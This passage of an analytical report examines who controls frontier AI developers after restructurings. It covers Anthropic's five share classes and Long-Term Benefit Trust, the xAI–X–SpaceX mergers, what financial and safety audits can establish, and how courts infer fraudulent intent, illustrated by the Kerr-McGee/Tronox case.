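Until recently, outsiders could not complete these steps for Anthropic. On 7 October 2026, loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, had to guess at parts of the arrangement in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) because the main agreements were secret. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the charter and bylaws as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5, and the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Anthropic blacked out large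 parts of its commercial contracts, which securities rules allow for confidential terms that are not material. An authority with the power to demand documents should ask for the full versions.

### Anthropic's five share classes

The table combines information from the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, Rijo, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Only Class A and Class N shares carry a claim on the company's profits.

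| Class | Holder | Votes on | What ends or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes while Class F exists | Cannot convert into another class |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
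| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the board, four of seven directors | Has no expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | A holder loses it on joining a competitor |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |

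The amended prospectus kept this structure, as Financial Express reported. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November, so the structure is now in force.

Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had several share classes, according to data that Lichtenberg cites. Founders of such companies typically own shares with extra votes and lose those votes as they sell. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, keep 50.1% of the general votes however many shares they sell or the company issues. According to figures in Financial Express, the seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. That is just under a tenth of the company on a fully diluted count. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still a majority of its general votes.

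Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes shares held by two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo. His listed total includes those shares and is only slightly higher than the other founders', so the proxies appear to add little to his power.

A different group of people, the trustees, controls the trust's single share. In late October they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. According to Anthropic, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

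The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen to dismiss him, or replace those directors with people who would. The prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

A right to fill most board seats gives less control if some stay empty. When loops described the board in early October, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The founders could therefore have won a vote on delaying a model, though he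 could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal. A reviewer should check who sits on the board today and whether the new charter keeps the tie-break.

### Who wins three votes

Suppose all seven founders remain in the LLC and every board seat is full. The founders agree with each other, but every other investor opposes them.

| Vote | Who takes part | Result if the founders are in favour and other investors are against | Result if the trust is also against |
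|---|---|---|---|
| Electing a trust-chosen director | The trust alone | The trust decides | The founders lose |
| Electing another director | Founder LLC and Class A | The founders win with at least 50.1% | The founders still win |
| Approving a merger | The board, then Founder LLC and Class A | The founders win if the board has approved the merger | The founders lose if the four trust-chosen directors vote no |

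Section 251 of the Delaware General Corporation Law generally requires the board to approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it. A majority of all the voting power must then support it. The trust's directors can block a merger at the board vote and the founders can block it at the shareholder vote, but neither group can complete one alone. The directors owe their duties to the company and need not follow the trustees' wishes, although the trustees can replace them. Employees would also vote if the merger were one of the limited matters on which Class E votes.

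Public investors cannot win any of these votes as long as the founders vote together. Even if every Class A holder wanted to accept a takeover bid, they would have only 49.9% of the votes. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the structure could obstruct unwanted mergers, tender offers and attempts to remove directors, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported.

The answers change if the founders are divided. Each of the seven continuing founders has one vote inside the LLC, so any four can direct its full 50.1%. If no majority forms, the LLC generally must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. A candidate for one of the other seats who won 70% of the Class A votes would then get 70% of the total.

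### When founders leave

Control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. A decision takes four votes when the LLC has seven founders, three when it has five, and two when it has three. After four departures, two people could therefore direct a majority of the general votes in a company that investors valued at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price.

If the number falls to two and stays there for 90 days, the Class F share ends. Class A holders would then decide mergers and elect three directors, and the trust would still choose the other four. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would also become staggered at that point, meaning that only some seats come up for election each year. If one of the three seats came up annually, a hostile investor would need three elections to win them all and would still have a minority of the board.

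*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This slightly overstates the trust's power, because trustees cannot set strategy and Class A holders could reject a merger that the board had approved. But no other group could then choose a majority of the directors.

### How the trust can be overruled

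Shareholders have been able to bypass the trustees since Anthropic created the trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers. The required supermajority increases over time because the need for commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful.

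People judge this failsafe differently depending on whom they want to protect. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the trust might have no real power if stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard paper that favored Anthropic's model over OpenAI's, and pointed to investors' ability to end the trust as the main difference. The failsafe limits the damage that unaccountable trustees could do, which matters to investors, but it also lets shareholders remove a trust that others may be relying on to slow a dangerous release.

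Another early worry was that the company and some long-term stockholders might be able to direct the trustees, because the trust agreement lets them enforce it. This now looks less serious. The writer who raised the concern later said in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that they had been told such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules, though they had not verified this.

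The listing changed who can overrule the trustees. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule them through their Class F share if the employees join them. A failsafe first described as protection for stockholders would depend on two groups of insiders. A reviewer should take the exact majorities required from the charter and the trust agreement, and check who would replace the founders in this process after Class F ends.

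Delaware law gives the trust some protection. Under section 242 of the General Corporation Law, a charter amendment needs the board's support and a majority of the voting power. If the amendment would harm one class's special rights, that class must also approve it in a separate vote. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could block an amendment that removed its right to elect directors. This protection does not prevent the use of a procedure for overruling the trust if that procedure is already in the charter or the trust agreement.

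A merger could also get around the separate class vote. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that preferred shareholders had no class vote on a merger that replaced their shares. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite result because Avatex's charter protected the class against changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A reviewer should look for similar words in the clauses that protect Class T. If they are missing, the trust depends on its directors to refuse such a merger.

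Another clause to look for is one that requires notice before the developer's models are transferred. Under the charter that loops described, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Advance notice would let the trustees replace directors before the weights were transferred. Because loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before listing, the older text cannot prove that the trust still has this right.

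### The arguments over founder control

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The case for insulation is stronger after a listing because anyone can buy listed shares, while a private company can often restrict who buys its shares. If stockholders could still end the trust by themselves, a fund or a rival might buy enough of the company to do it. With Class F in place, someone who bought every Class A share would not have a majority of the general votes.

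On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its AI systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as promising that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". The share structure lets the founders keep that promise against investors' wishes, but does not oblige them to.

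The case against founder control is that the trust was supposed to check everyone at Anthropic, including its managers. The founders include the chief executive and the president, and their LLC elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. If they can also overrule the trust with the employees' help, the people it supervises have a large say in whether that supervision continues. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

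Much depends on how independent the employees would be. Class E excludes the founders, so employees could refuse to help them. But the founders are among the employees' managers, and employees may own shares that would lose value if the company delayed a product. In November 2023, after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within days. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, but a reviewer should not assume they would side with the trust.

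Each argument is right about a different conflict, because Anthropic's structure protects its mission much better from investors than from its founders. If investors wanted a quick release while the founders and the trust wanted to wait, the investors would lose. If the founders wanted the release and the trust wanted to wait, the trust's directors could order a delay, but the founders could ask employees to help overrule the trust.

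### Musk's control of xAI, X and SpaceX

Elon Musk's companies have no comparable trust. Musk controlled xAI, the social network X and SpaceX before they merged, so ultimate control is simple to trace. In March 2025, xAI bought X with its own shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed in June. A reviewer who looked only for a new controller would miss these changes.

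At the announced values, X's owners received about 29% of the combined company in 2025, and xAI's owners received about 20% of the enlarged SpaceX in 2026. The investors who had chosen to back X, a social network, therefore ended up with roughly 6% of a rocket company with an AI subsidiary, before counting the shares that xAI issued to others between the two deals.

As xAI's owner, SpaceX can now choose xAI's directors without asking xAI's former investors. Those investors can influence the AI business only by voting their SpaceX shares.

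xAI's legal duties to the public had ended before either merger. Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation (PBC). In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had dropped the status by 9 May 2024 without announcing it. Neither the purchase of X nor the sale to SpaceX caused the change. A reviewer should therefore check a company's status in the state register on the date of each deal and not rely on how the company described itself when it was founded.

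Anthropic would find it harder to give up its public benefit corporation (PBC) status quietly. Since 2020, Delaware has let PBCs do this with a simple majority vote instead of two-thirds. The board must still propose the amendment, and a listed company must disclose the vote. The trust's directors could refuse to propose it and the founders could vote it down, so in practice both groups would have to agree.

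### Suppliers' responses to a change of control

A share register does not show how much a company depends on its suppliers. SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software with AI models, including OpenAI's. SpaceX competes directly with OpenAI through SpaceXAI. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

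OpenAI had no vote on SpaceX's purchase of Cursor and no authority to block it, but it could withdraw models that Cursor's customers used. A buyer who assumed that every model would remain available would have overpaid for Cursor. A reviewer of a similar deal should list the suppliers that compete with the new owner, check their termination rights, and ask how quickly the acquired company could replace what they provide.

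Anthropic's contracts show the same kind of dependence. SpaceXAI, a competitor that Musk controls, could terminate its contract and withdraw computing capacity that Anthropic uses. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%, but Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Google could use those terms to put pressure on Anthropic without casting a vote.

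## What financial and safety auditors can establish

Anyone who examines a restructuring relies heavily on figures and descriptions from the developer, and auditors check some of this material. Financial auditors give an opinion on the company's accounts, and safety auditors test its models or its procedures for handling them. Neither normally judges whether a restructuring was fair.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, and a developer that wants to list needs audits that meet them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, auditors give an unqualified ("clean") opinion when they conclude that the accounts as a whole present the company's finances fairly under the relevant accounting rules. A company can report a lopsided deal fairly, so a clean opinion does not mean the deal was good. Auditors of private companies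 and charities usually apply other American standards, and they name the standards they used in the audit report.

### Unusual transactions

Most restructurings are what auditors call significant unusual transactions, because they fall outside normal business or stand out for their timing, size or nature. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, requires the auditor to find out why the company made each one. The auditor reads the contracts, compares them with management's explanation, checks that the right people approved the deal, and considers whether the other parties can pay what they owe.

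The auditor then looks for warning signs. Some are common in AI groups, such as a deal that involves several entities in the same group, or a special-purpose vehicle that the company leaves out of its consolidated accounts. Others are a partner that could not afford its side of the deal without the company's help, and managers who care more about the accounting treatment than the deal's substance. A developer may have good reasons for any of these. Lenders to a data centre, for example, often want it in a separate company. The signs justify more questions but do not prove fraud.

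According to the PCAOB, "auditors do not make legal determinations of whether fraud has occurred". They look for intentional acts that misstate the accounts. If a developer moved its model weights to a sister company to escape a promise about safety testing but recorded the transfer correctly, the auditor would have no misstatement to report.

Auditors can also miss fraud that does affect the accounts. They rarely authenticate documents, and they may not discover a side agreement that both parties conceal. If they find evidence of fraud by senior managers, they must tell the board's audit committee before issuing their report, and in some cases the law also requires a report to the SEC. Auditors must record in their working papers the fraud risks they identified and how they responded. A regulator with subpoena powers should ask for these papers, because the published opinion may not mention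 the risks.

### Related parties

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2410*, auditors must ask management why the company dealt with a related party rather than an unrelated one. They ask similar questions of other employees and the audit committee, and they read the minutes of board meetings. If they see signs of a related party that management has not disclosed, they must investigate beyond asking management again.

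The standard's examples of such signs include assets transferred for nothing in return, interest-free loans, and low-priced sales to a middleman who resells for more. An affiliate that runs a developer's model without paying for it would fit the first example.

The auditor's duties are strictest if management states in the accounts that a related-party transaction took place on arm's-length terms. The auditor must find evidence for the claim, even if management prefaces it with "management believes". If the evidence is insufficient and management will not change the statement, the auditor should give a qualified opinion, which makes an exception for the problem, or an adverse one, which rejects the accounts. The PCAOB accepts that, except in routine transactions, it may be impossible to know what terms unrelated parties would have agreed to. Proof would be especially hard to find for the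 full weights of a frontier model, because developers rarely sell them to outsiders.

A company can avoid the problem by not claiming that the terms were at arm's length. The auditor may then never test the price, so readers of the accounts should check whether management made the claim.

### Why accounts rarely show the price of a transfer within a group

When a company buys a business from an unrelated seller, it generally records what it bought at fair value. If the same owner controls both companies, the receiving company normally records the assets at their carrying amount (the figure in the previous holder's books) under Subtopic 805-50 of the American accounting rules. It records any difference between that figure and the price as a change in equity, and the seller normally reports no profit.

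The carrying amount of model weights can be close to zero. Companies generally expense research costs as they incur them, so a developer may have spent billions of dollars on training without recording an asset of that size.

Suppose a developer carries model rights worth $25 billion at zero on its books and sells them to a sister company for $5 billion in cash. The sister company also records the rights at zero, as it would have if the price had been $50 billion, and treats the $5 billion as a payment to the two companies' common parent. The developer treats the cash as a contribution from the parent. The two entries cancel out in the parent's consolidated accounts, and the accounting rules do not require a note about such transactions. An auditor could properly give all three companies clean opinions.

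A reviewer who wants to know whether the price was fair needs a valuation, not just an audit report. Each subsidiary's own accounts, if they exist, are also useful because they should disclose the related-party transactions that the group's accounts omit.

The same rule could affect SpaceX's purchase of xAI. If Elon Musk held more than half the votes in both companies, they were under common control, and SpaceX would have recorded xAI's assets at their old carrying amounts, so the $250 billion price would not appear as the cost of the business. SpaceX would also present earlier periods as if the companies had already been combined, so a reader would need each company's older accounts to see how it performed alone.

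### When a special-purpose vehicle belongs in the accounts

A company that holds most of the votes in another company normally consolidates it, meaning that it adds the other's assets and debts to its own. Developers and their suppliers can set up special-purpose vehicles in which votes have little effect, because contracts decide almost everything in advance. Topic 810 of the accounting rules has a separate test for such vehicles. It applies, for example, when the owners have put in too little money for the vehicle to finance itself, or when they lack the power to make its main decisions.

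Under this test, a company must consolidate the vehicle if it has both of the following:

- the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance
- a duty to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the vehicle

Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture that holds Meta's Hyperion data centre, but if this test applies, that stake alone does not determine who should consolidate the venture. An auditor would ask who decides how to build and run the site, and who loses money if Meta leaves.

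Broadcom may also have to consolidate the $63 billion vehicle that will lease chips to Anthropic, because it has guaranteed part of the chips' value. Broadcom could bear large losses, so the answer depends mostly on whether it has power over the vehicle, such as the right to decide what happens to the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Even if Anthropic does not consolidate the vehicle, it must normally record a lease liability once it can use the equipment. Before then, the commitment may appear only in the notes to its accounts.

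Companies have to keep reassessing who has the power, so a restructuring that changes one contractual right could move billions of dollars of debt onto or off a developer's balance sheet without anyone borrowing or repaying anything.

### Going concern

Accounts normally assume that a company is a "going concern", meaning it can keep paying its debts without emergency measures. The PCAOB's *AS 2415* requires the auditor to evaluate whether there is substantial doubt that the company can do so for up to one year after the date of the accounts. Warning signs include repeated losses, uneconomic long-term commitments and the loss of a key licence. If management plans to keep the company going by selling assets, the auditor considers whether the company's loan contracts allow the sale.

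The Center for Audit Quality, an American body that represents audit firms, explains that managers have their own duty to disclose substantial doubt about the company's ability to stay in business. They must look one year ahead from the date the company issues its accounts. For accounts dated 31 December 2026 and issued on 1 March 2027, the auditor would look ahead to the end of 2027 and managers to 1 March 2028.

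Both periods are short for a frontier developer. A going-concern evaluation of Anthropic in September 2026 would have covered the $70.7 billion of computing commitments due within a year, but almost none of the roughly $381 billion due from then to the end of 2030. The PCAOB also warns that an auditor's report that raises no doubt about a company's survival is not an assurance that the company will survive.

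An auditor's opinion applies to the entity whose accounts were audited. A group can be financially healthy even if one subsidiary, left with lawsuits and no model, could not pay its debts. An opinion on the group's accounts gives that subsidiary's creditors little protection, so they should look for an audit of the subsidiary's own accounts.

### Missing evidence and unaudited figures

If an auditor cannot get the necessary evidence, the PCAOB's *AS 3105* generally allows either a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion. The auditor should ordinarily disclaim if the client imposed a significant restriction, for example by refusing access to the contract for a transfer. Either response can also be right if the evidence is unavailable because of the company's record-retention policy.

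An auditor can still give a clean opinion when evidence is missing only because an event hasn't happened yet. Nobody can know how a pending lawsuit will end, for example, so the test is whether the available evidence supports management's estimate and disclosure.

Listed companies rarely publish a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, partly because the SEC will not normally accept one. For example, PwC's *4230.1 Going Concern Modifications [AS 2415]* notes that the auditing standard permits a disclaimer or a qualified or adverse opinion over going concern, but that none of these meets the SEC's requirements. The SEC does accept an explanatory paragraph about substantial doubt. A dispute over evidence is therefore more likely to show up as late accounts or a change of auditor, which a listed company must report along with certain disagreements that came before it.

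Prospectuses often include pro forma figures, which estimate what a company's finances would have looked like if a merger or restructuring had happened earlier. A reviewer may want these figures most, but the PCAOB lets companies label them as unaudited. The merger itself still needs auditing.

### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Even accurate accounts can mislead a reader who looks at only one figure. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). About $72.4 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and other financial instruments that can turn into Anthropic shares. The operating loss, which excludes these revaluations, was $693 million.

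For example, suppose a developer borrows $1 billion and lets the lender exchange the debt for shares currently worth the same amount. If the shares triple in value, the lender's right is worth about $3 billion. A developer that records the debt at fair value must then report a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. The loss results from the way the developer raised the money, since the same rise in the share price would have caused no loss if the investor had bought $1 billion of ordinary shares.

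Anthropic's quarterly results follow this pattern. The table's second- and third-quarter figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $66.3 billion |
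| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic made an operating profit only in the second quarter, when it also reported by far its largest net loss. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May.

Commentators judged the business by different figures. Mowshowitz called Anthropic profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and argued that the notes had in effect already become shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) also gave an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, a measure outside the standard accounting rules. Cash flow is the most important figure for judging whether a company can pay its bills soon, but it is not the same as profit, and Anthropic had an operating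 loss in that half-year. The revaluation also matters, because noteholders who receive cheap shares reduce everyone else's stake.

OpenAI's results appear to have a similar gap. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors puts OpenAI's operating loss at $20.9 billion and its net loss at $60.4 billion, and attributes most of the difference to revaluing the same kind of instruments.

A reviewer comparing a developer's finances before and after a restructuring should separate the effect of convertible notes. When the notes turn into shares, a large liability disappears and the company looks stronger, although it has received no new money. For a solvency test, it matters whether the holders could have demanded cash. If they could only take shares, the liability would not have stopped the company from paying its other creditors.

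### What safety auditors can check

A safety auditor can test how a model behaves, or check whether staff followed a procedure, such as holding back a release until the tests were finished. The results apply to the model and procedures as they were at the time of the audit.

The rules for safety audits are much weaker than those for financial audits. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors must appoint and oversee the financial auditor, and the PCAOB inspects audit firms. A developer can usually choose its own safety auditor, set the audit's scope and decide who reads the report.

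California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to commission an audit. The 2025 text of SB 813, another California bill, would let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The organizations would report to the attorney general and the legislature each year.

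The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require auditors to enroll with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires, and to give the audited company a report. The bill sets rules for who may audit and how they must behave, so another law would have to make the audit itself compulsory. The bill does not require auditors to compare a developer's commitments before and after a restructuring.

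Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Anthropic has separately committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will do this whether or not other developers do, but will slow its development of more capable models only if the whole industry does. Embedded evaluators could learn of a planned transfer of model weights earlier than an auditor who visits once a year. However, the pledge might not cover a sister company that receives the weights.

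A safety audit can also miss a lost commitment if the auditor checks only current policy. Suppose a developer promises outsiders 30 days to test each model before release. After a restructuring, the subsidiary that now holds the models adopts a policy that gives them only five. An auditor who compares the subsidiary's conduct only with this policy will find full compliance.

An audit's terms need to address restructurings explicitly, whether the audit takes place under a statute such as Illinois' SB 315, the accord or a private contract. The terms should cover every affiliate that can hold or run the models, and require a new audit when a model changes hands. They should also make the developer's earlier commitments part of the standard, and require that the report go to someone outside management, such as a regulator or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

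Accountants can do some of this work without an AI specialist. They already offer "agreed-upon procedures", in which they carry out specific checks and report the results without giving an overall opinion. A regulator could request such a check to confirm that the new holder of a model had signed every testing agreement that bound the previous holder. A safety auditor would still have to check whether the new holder carries out the tests.

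### What securities review adds

SEC staff comment on draft prospectuses and can ask for clearer or fuller disclosure. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company's governance structure as "novel" and directs readers to the sections that explain it.

A company can also change its disclosures during the review. Rijo reported that Anthropic's amendment of 2 November added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. Comparing successive versions shows what a company changed. The SEC generally publishes its staff's comments and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after the review ends, so Anthropic's letters could appear from mid-December 2026. They may show whether the staff asked about safety commitments or only about revenue and leases.

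Legal liability gives companies a reason to be careful. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a registration statement. Defendants can include the company, its directors, the underwriters and, for the accounts it audited, the audit firm. A promise about safety therefore carries more legal risk in a prospectus than in a blog post. But if investors won, they would recover their losses, and the court would not order the company to keep the promise. Liability also encourages vague wording. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

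OpenAI has started the same process. PitchBook (2026) dates OpenAI's confidential filing to 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic's. The SEC's staff can review a confidential draft before the public sees it, but the company must normally publish its filing at least 15 days before it begins marketing the shares to investors. Anthropic published on 26 October and announced a price range exactly 15 days later. If OpenAI followed the same timetable, its critics would have about two weeks to study the prospectus before the marketing started.

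EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits that criticized the recapitalization, has asked the SEC for fuller disclosure by OpenAI. A prospectus could answer some of the questions the attorneys general left open. The SEC's staff would have good reason to insist on disclosure of how many shares the Foundation's warrant could yield, because those shares would dilute investors' holdings. The total of the old profit caps is less certain to appear, because OpenAI could argue that it no longer affects anyone buying shares.

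SEC rules also require a prospectus to describe significant related-party transactions from roughly the last three financial years. If OpenAI published its prospectus in 2027, that period would include the October 2025 recapitalization, in which Microsoft was both a large shareholder and a supplier. It would not include the nonprofit's 2019 transfer of assets.

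## Inferring improper intent from indicators

Courts and regulators often need to know why a company restructured, but they seldom have direct evidence. Executives rarely write down that they want to escape creditors or mislead investors, and when they testify they have good reason to claim a more respectable motive. Courts therefore infer an improper purpose from circumstances known as indicators of intent, or "badges of fraud" in the law of voidable transfers.

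England's Parliament outlawed transfers meant to cheat creditors in 1571, and the American rule descends from that statute, according to an official comment published by the North Carolina General Assembly. In *Twyne's Case* (1601), a debtor facing a lawsuit secretly gave everything he owned to one of his creditors, but kept possession of his sheep and went on marking them as his own. The court inferred fraud from the secrecy, the pending lawsuit, the size of the gift and his continued use of the animals, all of which are still on the modern list.

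### The eleven factors

Section 4(b) of the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act (UVTA) lists eleven factors that a court may consider, along with any others it finds relevant. The developers in the table are hypothetical.

| Factor | What it could look like at an AI developer | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The transfer was to an insider | The developer sells its model weights to a sister company | Many groups keep their intellectual property in one subsidiary |
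| 2. The debtor kept possession or control | The developer sells the weights but still decides how the model runs | It licensed the model back so that customers had no interruption |
| 3. The debtor disclosed or concealed the transfer | Lenders learn of the sale months later | The details would have revealed trade secrets or security measures |
| 4. Someone had sued the debtor or threatened to | The sale follows a lawsuit over injuries that a model caused | Large developers face lawsuits almost all the time |
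| 5. The transfer covered substantially all the debtor's assets | One contract moves the weights, the code and the research team | Most of a developer's value lies in a few assets |
| 6. The debtor absconded | Managers leave the country and ignore court orders | The company moved openly and still answers the court |
| 7. The debtor removed or concealed assets | Staff copy the weights to a foreign server and leave them off an asset list | The copy is a routine backup |
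| 8. Whether the debtor received reasonably equivalent value | An affiliate pays $5 billion for rights worth $25 billion | Experts disagreed widely about an untested model |
| 9. The debtor was insolvent or soon became so | The seller cannot pay its computing bills two months later | A funding round failed unexpectedly |
| 10. The transfer came shortly before or after a substantial debt | The developer moves the weights a week before signing a large computing contract | It signs such contracts every few months |
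| 11. The debtor passed essential assets to a secured lender, which passed them to an insider | A lender seizes the weights and sells them to the founder's new company | The founder made the highest bid in an open auction |

Factors 3 and 8 can also help the developer, since open disclosure and a fair price suggest a proper purpose. North Carolina's version of the act adds legitimate estate or tax planning as a factor, which mainly points to innocence.

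Several definitions extend the list's reach. According to the official comments published by the Maine Legislature, the act has counted a licence as a transfer since 2014, so a developer cannot avoid it by licensing the weights to an affiliate instead of selling them. The statutory list of insiders is not exhaustive, and a court can add people with a similarly close relationship to the debtor. Under the comments, value is also judged from the creditors' point of view. An affiliate's promise to handle a model safely gives creditors nothing they can collect, even though it may matter a great deal to the public.

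Control is harder to assess for model weights than for physical property, because a developer can sell its weights and keep a perfect copy. A reviewer should ask who can run, change or delete the model after the sale.

The legal effect of the factors varies by state. California's standard jury instruction, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 4201. Factors to Consider in Determining Actual Intent* (2006), tells jurors that one or more factors "may suggest" improper intent. Courts applying Oklahoma law have held that several factors together create a presumption of improper intent, which the defendant must rebut with strong evidence. The UVTA's comments reject such a presumption. A creditor of a developer based in California should therefore expect to carry the burden of proof throughout.

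### How Kerr-McGee left its liabilities in Tronox

The *Tronox* case was decided under Oklahoma's statute. It concerned Kerr-McGee, an oil company founded in 1929 that had also mined uranium, made chemicals for rocket fuel and treated wood with creosote, a possible carcinogen. According to *Memorandum of Opinion, After Trial* by Gropper (2013), the federal bankruptcy judge who tried the case, the company had more than 2,700 environmental sites in 47 states, was spending over $160 million a year on clean-up and faced 9,450 claims from people exposed to creosote.

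By 2005 Kerr-McGee had two businesses left. Oil and gas made an operating profit of about $1.8 billion that year, and titanium dioxide, a white pigment, made $106 million. The old liabilities put off potential buyers of the whole company. Anadarko, another oil company, had considered buying it in 2002 but decided against it after estimating the future environmental cost at "$BILLIONS".

Kerr-McGee separated the two businesses over several years:

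- **2000 and 2001:** The investment bank Lehman Brothers advised managers that a spin-off could isolate the oil and gas business from the old liabilities. In a spin-off, a company turns one of its businesses into a separate company and gives the shares to its own shareholders.
- **December 2002:** Kerr-McGee moved its oil and gas subsidiaries to a new holding company, which paid nothing for them. The old company kept the liabilities.
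- **Early 2005:** Managers looked for a buyer for the pigment business. One bidder, Ineos, would have paid $1.2 billion without the old liabilities but only $300 million with them.
- **November 2005:** The pigment company, now called Tronox, borrowed $550 million and sold some of its shares to the public. It passed about $762 million to Kerr-McGee and kept $40 million in cash.
- **March 2006:** Kerr-McGee gave its remaining Tronox shares to its own shareholders. Within months Anadarko bought the oil and gas business for about $18 billion.

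Tronox struggled almost immediately. In 2007 the old liabilities used up 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, even though the company had cut clean-up spending below Kerr-McGee's level. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2009, and a trust for people and governments with environmental and injury claims took over Tronox's lawsuit against Kerr-McGee.

### How the court reasoned from facts to intent

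After a 34-day trial, Gropper ruled that Kerr-McGee had intended to hinder and delay its creditors. He did not have to find that it had deceived them. The prospectus had disclosed that Tronox was taking on the liabilities, but the law forbids hindering creditors even when it is done openly.

The judge treated the steps from 2002 to 2006 as a single plan. Cleary Gottlieb's *Bankruptcy Court Rules That Spinoff Was a Fraudulent Transfer* notes that this let the court reach back to early events despite a four-year time limit. Developers also restructure in stages, so when the first step takes place, a reviewer should look for documents that describe the final aim.

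Gropper's reasoning began with the consequences, before he considered any badge of fraud. People intend a result if they want it or are substantially certain that it will follow. Kerr-McGee had put more than 80% of its assets beyond the reach of creditors with claims from its old businesses, and this was bound to make their claims harder to collect. He then examined what the managers had known and done:

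- Kerr-McGee's outside lawyer testified that the company had insisted on a deal that kept the old liabilities away from the oil and gas business.
- Managers rejected a proposal by Lehman to divide the liabilities in proportion to each business's assets.
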